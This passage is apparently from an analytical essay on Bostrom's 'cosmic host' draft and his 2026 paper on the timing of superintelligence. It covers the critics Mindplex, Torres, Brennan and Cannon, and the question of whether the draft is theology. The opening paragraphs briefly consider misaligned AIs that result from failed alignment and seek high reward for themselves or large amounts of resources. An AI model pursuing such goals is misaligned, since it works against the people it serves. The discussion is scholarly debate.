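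That preference could reverse if alignment usually fails in a way that produces the same goal on every planet, and if most members of the host are themselves the results of such failures. They might then want us to fail too, because our AI would pursue the same goal. They would not object to it seeking many resources, since it would use them for what they want. If failures instead produce several competing goals, the new AI might be a rival, and the host may again prefer that we succeed.

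The reversal requires the failed AIs to want the same outcome, not just to have goals that are worded alike. Bostrom makes a related point about indexical goals, which refer to whoever holds them. If every AI wants high reward for itself, another AI with the same desire doesn't help the others. They would rather we built one that wanted *them* to have high reward. So even if alignment failed the same way everywhere, the host would have no reason to welcome our failure if each AI cared only about itself.

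Bostrom uses the same point against a more comforting argument, which he considers very shaky. It holds that if the host consists of superintelligences built by creatures like us, whatever we build is another draw from the same pool and therefore fair to everyone. But some members may have other origins, such as gods, and cosmic norms may not simply average the members' preferences.

Bostrom also mentions an option between success and failure. It may be technically easier to give a superintelligence resource-satiable goals, or other properties a host would like, than to align it fully with what humans want. This could be good for the host and still leave humans with much less than they hoped for. Even if the host would prefer one of these outcomes, humans aren't obliged to bring it about, and they still have strong reasons of their own to avoid building an AI that could kill them.

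### The charge that Bostrom wants to hurry

*Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* (2024), an article in the online magazine Mindplex, contrasts the draft with the fears that *Superintelligence* stirred up, and says Bostrom "seems to come even closer" to the view that we should build superintelligence fast. The writer admits that Bostrom's many caveats make it hard to know what he really thinks, but treats them partly as a way to protect his "plausible deniability".

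Bostrom's caveats change the conclusion, however. Mindplex quotes his statement that delays would increase the probability that we never build superintelligence, but omits the example of a destructive race that follows it. His summary of the timeline argument says only that, other things being equal, the host appears to disfavour delays that *significantly* increase that probability. He adds that the host may prefer that we solve alignment, as long as the risk of permanent failure doesn't rise much and the result is friendly enough to the host.

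Bostrom says in his conclusions that the host may favour paths with "high surety", meaning a high probability both that we build superintelligence and that it becomes a good cosmic citizen. This could favour waiting. Suppose building now has a 60% chance of producing a good cosmic citizen, and ten years of work would raise this to 70%. Even with a 4.9% risk that the delay prevents us from building superintelligence, the overall chance of a good citizen would rise to about 67%.

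Bostrom also says that the draft is "not an attempt to cover all possibly relevant factors" in an overall assessment of humanity's situation. So Mindplex is right that he gives a new reason to worry about stopping AI permanently, but that is far from recommending that it be built fast.

### Timing without the cosmic host

The 2026 paper is better evidence that Bostrom has become more favorable to building superintelligence sooner, although its reasons are quite different. He sets aside simulations, aliens, theology and other "arcane" matters, citing the cosmic host draft as an example, and considers only the interests of people alive today. Deaths during a delay, which he thought a host might barely notice, become the main harm of waiting. He puts them at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, matching the lower of the two figures implied by the 2024 draft.

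His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, if all goes well, they have about 1,400, because medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching raises life expectancy if the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The calculation ignores the option of waiting for a safer launch, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long a wait is worthwhile. Let p be the risk of catastrophe today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best waiting time is:

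t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best policy is to launch at once. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best policy is to launch immediately if the initial risk is 5%, wait about eight months if it is 20%, and wait about nine years if it is 50%.

In a more detailed model, safety improves fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, because they can then test the actual system. The best plan in this model is often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point sooner than we otherwise would and then pausing for a few months or years.

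He still finds a pause more attractive when a leading developer spends its lead on safety than when it comes from an international prohibition. He worries that a prohibition could become permanent, or require an enforcement system that drifts towards totalitarianism. But he now allows for a middle course, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. He also thinks a government moratorium is less likely to last too long if it comes from technical policymaking than from a mass movement against AI.

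Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls the paper a case for "cautious acceleration" and "a striking evolution" in Bostrom's thinking. Olle Haggstrom, a mathematical statistician whose praise for *Superintelligence* is still on Bostrom's website, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that choosing the best overall timeline would require considering other important factors that he leaves out, including the interests of future generations. In a footnote, he cites his earlier finding that, from an impersonal point of view, which counts everyone who might ever live, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of existential catastrophe. A cosmic host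 might well accept such delays too, if a century is negligible to it.

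## Is the paper speculative theology?

Émile P. Torres, an American philosopher and historian of ideas, argues that the outlook Bostrom shares with much of Silicon Valley works like a religion. Torres, who used to share that outlook, grew up as an evangelical Christian, left the faith, and took up transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology. Torres says in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres says they were in the movement from 2009 to 2019 and complains that major outlets still give its members a platform, linking to an October 2026 episode of the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times* with Bostrom as an example.

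Torres wrote three articles for the online magazine Truthdig in 2025, and none of them mentions "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host". Only the April article, *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, mentions Bostrom. In it, Torres calls him "one of the leading prophets of The Mindset", which is the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff's name for the belief that digital beings will soon replace biological ones. Torres also quotes Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture", which is roughly that unless research effectively stops, we will eventually gain every important capability that technology could provide. Torres treats this as an example of the view that nothing can stop technological progress. But the conjecture applies only if research continues, and Bostrom spends an appendix of the cosmic host draft worrying that progress might stop for good.

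Torres's 19 June article in Truthdig, *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, is about people who would welcome or accept the end of the human species. Torres's October article there, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Neither article names Bostrom. So Torres is criticizing a movement, and whether the criticism applies to Bostrom's draft is a separate question.

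### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group seven ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL:

- transhumanism;
- Extropianism, an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism;
- singularitarianism, which looks forward to AI that surpasses human intelligence;
- modern cosmism, which hopes that minds will spread through the universe;
- Rationalism, an online movement devoted to better reasoning;
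- effective altruism, which uses evidence to find the ways of doing the most good;
- longtermism, which makes improving the far future a moral priority.

Torres says that these ideologies overlap, share a history going back to the late 1980s, and lead towards a "cosmic posthuman utopia" in which trillions of digital people live in virtual worlds spread across the galaxies. Torres also says that every major company racing to build superintelligence came out of this movement, and that profit became an important motive only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

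The comparison with religion is based on what believers expect and hope for. They expect the present world to end soon. They hope for immortality, by freezing their bodies or copying their minds into computers, and for a paradise afterwards. They also expect a god, which they plan to build themselves. In the April article, Torres quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing superintelligence as "a magic intelligence in the sky".

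Torres thinks the creed is dangerous because of how its followers understand extinction. Terminal extinction means that our species disappears forever, and final extinction means that it also leaves no successors, such as superintelligent AIs. According to Torres, most of the movement fears only final extinction. Some members want successors to replace us, while others don't mind either way, a position Torres calls "extinction neutralism". Torres expects both attitudes to lead to terminal extinction, because the successors would find better uses for the resources that keep us alive. In the October article, Torres calls for a permanent ban on building superintelligence, whereas Bostrom tentatively suggests that a host would dislike delays that greatly increase the chance that we never build it.

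Torres has good evidence about some individuals. Yudkowsky has said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about one another, though he added that this is not the choice we face. The evidence is weaker for others. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that fulfilling our potential would probably transform us into something beyond today's humanity, but Torres admits Ord never says our species should then die out. Torres infers that it would die out, but this is a prediction about what posthumans would do, not a report of what Ord wants.

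One passage in Bostrom's draft fits Torres's description fairly well. In the appendix on delay, he counts human extinction as one of the ways we might never build superintelligence, as if our survival mattered mainly for what comes after us. But in that passage he is asking what a host would mind, not why extinction would be bad, and he doesn't recommend replacing humans anywhere in the draft. A critic who shares Torres's concerns would do better to criticize the abstract, where Bostrom says caring only about humans and other earthly beings may be objectionable.

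The draft also differs from the religion Torres describes. The gods of TESCREAL are beings we will build or become, and they will save us. Most of Bostrom's possible hosts would exist whatever we did, and he gives no assurance that they would save anyone.

Ozy Brennan replies to the TESCREAL thesis in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan writes that atheists who expect neither divine justice nor an afterlife have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that. If a community working for a better world counts as a religion, Brennan is "all for religion". This is a reasonable defence of the movement, but it hardly applies to Bostrom's draft. Brennan's atheists improve the world themselves because they expect no help from above, whereas Bostrom reopens the possibility that somebody above us has wishes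 and may act on them.

### The case from Bostrom's own words

The LessWrong essay *what can we say about the cosmic host* raises a version of the charge that does concern the draft. It asks whether the host is a useful abstraction or speculation that crosses several fields, including theology. Plenty in Bostrom's text supports the second answer.

Bostrom lists "a divine being or beings" among the host's possible members and supposes they could do by supernatural means what advanced civilisations do with technology. To explain why a host might leave us alone, he mentions the idea that God refrains from intervening to leave room for human free will. To explain how we might later come under a host's control, he mentions the idea that God shapes the fate of souls more directly once "their mundane sojourn is complete". He cites the "greatest being" of some theologies as a host that is unified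 by definition. In his conclusions, he still describes the host's members as "natural and/or supernatural".

Even some of Bostrom's naturalistic passages sound religious. If we live in a simulation, he writes, people who have died in it might be able to go on living, which would be a form of afterlife. He also recommends humility and deference towards beings of higher status, and suggests that their norms may cover our attitudes and ways of thinking as well as our actions.

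Together, these passages describe an unseen power that may have made us, holds back so that we can choose freely, has laws that may be part of morality, and may deal with us after death. Most of this resembles medieval theology. Bostrom almost certainly noticed the resemblance, since he wrote about a genealogy of simulator gods in 2003.

### Taking God out of the argument

Bostrom never relies on a religious example alone. Each time he uses one, Bostrom also gives a natural example that makes the same point:

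| Point | Religious example | Natural example |
|---|---|---|
| A host may exist | A powerful deity | Simulators, or civilisations elsewhere in an infinite universe |
| It may choose not to control us | God leaves room for free will | A simulator whose purpose requires non-interference |
| We may come within its reach later | God shapes the fate of souls after death | We meet a more advanced civilisation |
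| It may have a single will | A greatest being | Advanced societies whose values converge |

A reader can delete the whole middle column without removing any step of the argument, but the argument becomes weaker in two places. A deity is one of the few candidates that would have direct access to our world, so without one the argument depends more heavily on the simulation hypothesis. Believers also commonly hold that God is perfectly good, which would explain why God's wishes deserve deference. Simulators and aliens might not be perfectly good, so Bostrom needs another basis for their moral authority.

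A resemblance to religion doesn't show that any premise is false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the theory partly because it reminded them of Genesis. It turned out to be broadly right, and the discovery in the 1960s of radiation left over from the hot early universe persuaded most of them. Critics should likewise judge the premise that space is infinite by the astronomical evidence, not by how much the conclusion sounds like scripture.

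People can also reason about powerful beings without worshipping them. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Ross Douthat on Why Religion Makes More Sense Than You Think*, the economist Tyler Cowen asks how believing the simulation argument differs from being religious. Douthat, a Catholic columnist, answers that the simulation hypothesis serves some of the functions of a polytheistic or Gnostic religion (the Gnostics held that a lesser god made the material world). The hypothesis offers an account of who made the world, but a person can accept it without praying to the makers or thinking them good.

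Bostrom models our relations with the host on citizenship, which may give us some say in what the norms should be. This differs from most religions, in which worshippers have no say in the commandments.

Bostrom's interest in our attitudes is harder to explain this way, because law mostly concerns what citizens do. But if distant powers respond to their predictions of our behaviour, they need to know how we make decisions. A civilisation that cooperates only when its calculations favour cooperation is a riskier partner than one that cooperates out of settled goodwill, so a host could care about our motives for the same reason a business partner does.

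### Believers who welcomed the paper

The draft delighted some religious readers. Lincoln Cannon, a technologist and philosopher, co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association and returned to belief after almost a decade as an atheist. In *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), he quotes Bostrom's five main conclusions but replaces "cosmic host" with "God", so the first begins "There probably exists a [God]".

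For Cannon, the draft supports his own New God Argument, which he developed partly from Bostrom's simulation argument. Its main steps are:

1. The Faith Assumption: we trust that humanity has a superhuman future.
2. The Creation Argument: if beings like our superhuman descendants would create many worlds like ours, such beings probably created our world too. They need not have used computers.
3. The Compassion Argument: intelligent beings of roughly equal power tend to cooperate, and cooperation carried to its limit is practically the same as compassion.
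4. Anyone who trusts in humanity's superhuman future should therefore also trust that a compassionate, superhuman creator already exists.

Cannon's main complaint is that atheist transhumanists are inconsistent, and he has a point against some of them. Someone who is sure that our descendants will run vast numbers of ancestor simulations needs a reason to think that nobody is running one now. But a transhumanist can expect humanity to thrive and also expect it to have no interest in running such simulations, which is the second of the three possibilities in Bostrom's 2003 paper. The Faith Assumption rules out only the first, that almost all civilisations fail before they reach the necessary technology. It is also an act of trust, not evidence, so it gives people who are unsure whether humanity will survive no reason to believe in a creator.

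The third step has a more serious problem. Cannon's reason for expecting cooperation applies to beings of similar power, but a cosmic host would be far more powerful than we are. Superintelligences might treat one another considerately and still neglect everyone weaker, as rival empires have sometimes kept the peace with each other while plundering their colonies.

Cannon finds parallels to Mormon teaching throughout the draft. A host that refrains from control reminds him of a God who gave up power over the world so that we could learn to become like God. Cosmic norms remind him of the teaching of Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, that more intelligent Gods use laws to help others advance. Bostrom suggests that a host may care more about whether we build a good superintelligence than about how fast we do it, and Cannon connects this to the Book of Mormon's advice not to run faster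 than one has strength.

Cannon describes himself as devoutly religious and Bostrom as "not remotely religious", but they disagree more about terminology than about what exists. Cannon is less open to the supernatural than Bostrom. His God is entirely natural, though "miraculously powerful" by human standards, and he considers belief in anything beyond nature even more incoherent than atheist transhumanism.

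But the new name changes the meaning. Cannon says that Bostrom's superhuman intelligence exists "immanently", meaning within our world. Bostrom argues only that a host probably exists somewhere, and the hosts he has most reason to believe in are too distant to be present here in any ordinary sense. His definition also covers powers that are indifferent to us or at war with one another, which few people would call God.

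Cannon presented his essay at a colloquium on AI and religion. Mindplex reported that the speakers also discussed parallels between religion and the simulation hypothesis. The draft later framed his conversation on the Christian Transhumanist podcast. According to the show notes for the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Ep 51*, the episode explains why Bostrom has "found God" (the quotation marks are in the notes). The notes also list Cannon's view that you can't be genuine friends with someone incapable of being your enemy. Bostrom makes a similar point about freedom with his example of the parents and the family farm.

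### Wishes that nobody can check

The replies work well for the claim that a host exists, which observation can make more or less likely. Astronomers can measure whether space is curved, and a search for alien life might succeed. Observation tells us much less about what a host wants. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that a distant host wants us to defer to it (call this A) and a 40% chance that it wants us to think for ourselves (B). The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. New evidence should change them according to Bayes' rule:

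new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true / chance of the evidence if B is true)

If astronomers search the sky and find nothing, that result is equally likely under either hypothesis about what a host beyond our horizon wants. The fraction is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1.5 to 1. The same is true of almost anything else we could observe, so you end up with the answer you started with.

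A message from the host would be an exception, and Bostrom allows that one might come. We would then have to tell a true revelation from a false one, a problem theologians know well. A being powerful enough to contact us across the cosmos might also be able to deceive us.

Bostrom acknowledges that, without direct communication, one might think our only access to the host's moral views is through "our own thinking about morality". He still thinks it helps to imagine how things look from another perspective. It may, but we can easily end up attributing our own opinions to the host. Readers of the draft have already described quite different hosts. Cannon's resembles the God of Mormonism. The LessWrong essay arrives at norms of accurate belief and reduced suffering that many of the forum's users would endorse anyway. Bostrom, who has long worried that humanity might never reach its potential,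 describes a host that would probably dislike delays that risk becoming permanent. Any of them could be right, but we would expect this pattern if people were describing their own values.

Theologians call reasoning about God without relying on revelation "natural theology," and the term suits this part of the draft. This matters in practice because Bostrom uses the host's wishes to compare a voluntary pause with a global moratorium, a choice that would affect everyone, including people who don't believe in any host. He could make much the same case against a moratorium from human interests, as he did in 2026. Critics could then check his death rates and argue about his estimates of risk, whereas they have no comparable way to check a claim about what the host would prefer.
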